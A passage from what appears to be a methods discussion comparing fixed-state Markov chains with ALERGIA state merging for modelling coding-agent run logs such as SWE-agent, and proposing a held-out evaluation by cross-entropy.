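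State merging could help when the log is large and behaviour depends on history that no predicate records. A failed memory test alone does not justify it. On SWE-agent, for example, an engineer could probably recover much of the missing memory just by adding the agent's own last action to the state.

The two approaches are easy to compare because the version of ALERGIA with labelled states returns the fixed-state chain when α is small enough. A larger α lets it split a fixed state when the log provides evidence for doing so. Neither Lopez-Miguel and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues tested whether such splits improve predictions on new runs.

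A direct comparison would give both methods the same labels, including any safety predicates, and the same smoothing. It would reserve some tasks only for testing and repeat the learning on logs of different sizes, from about 50 runs to several thousand. It would also include a third model, whose states record the agent's last two actions, to check whether merging does better than a slightly improved fixed definition. The models could be compared by their cross-entropy on the test runs. About 200 test runs would usually be enough to show which model is better if the difference were as large as that between the coding agent's six-state automaton and its single-test chain.

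Failure rates from the start of a run would not distinguish the models, so the test should also include predictions from the middle of a run, such as how often agents submit after their next test when they have already gone back to editing twice.
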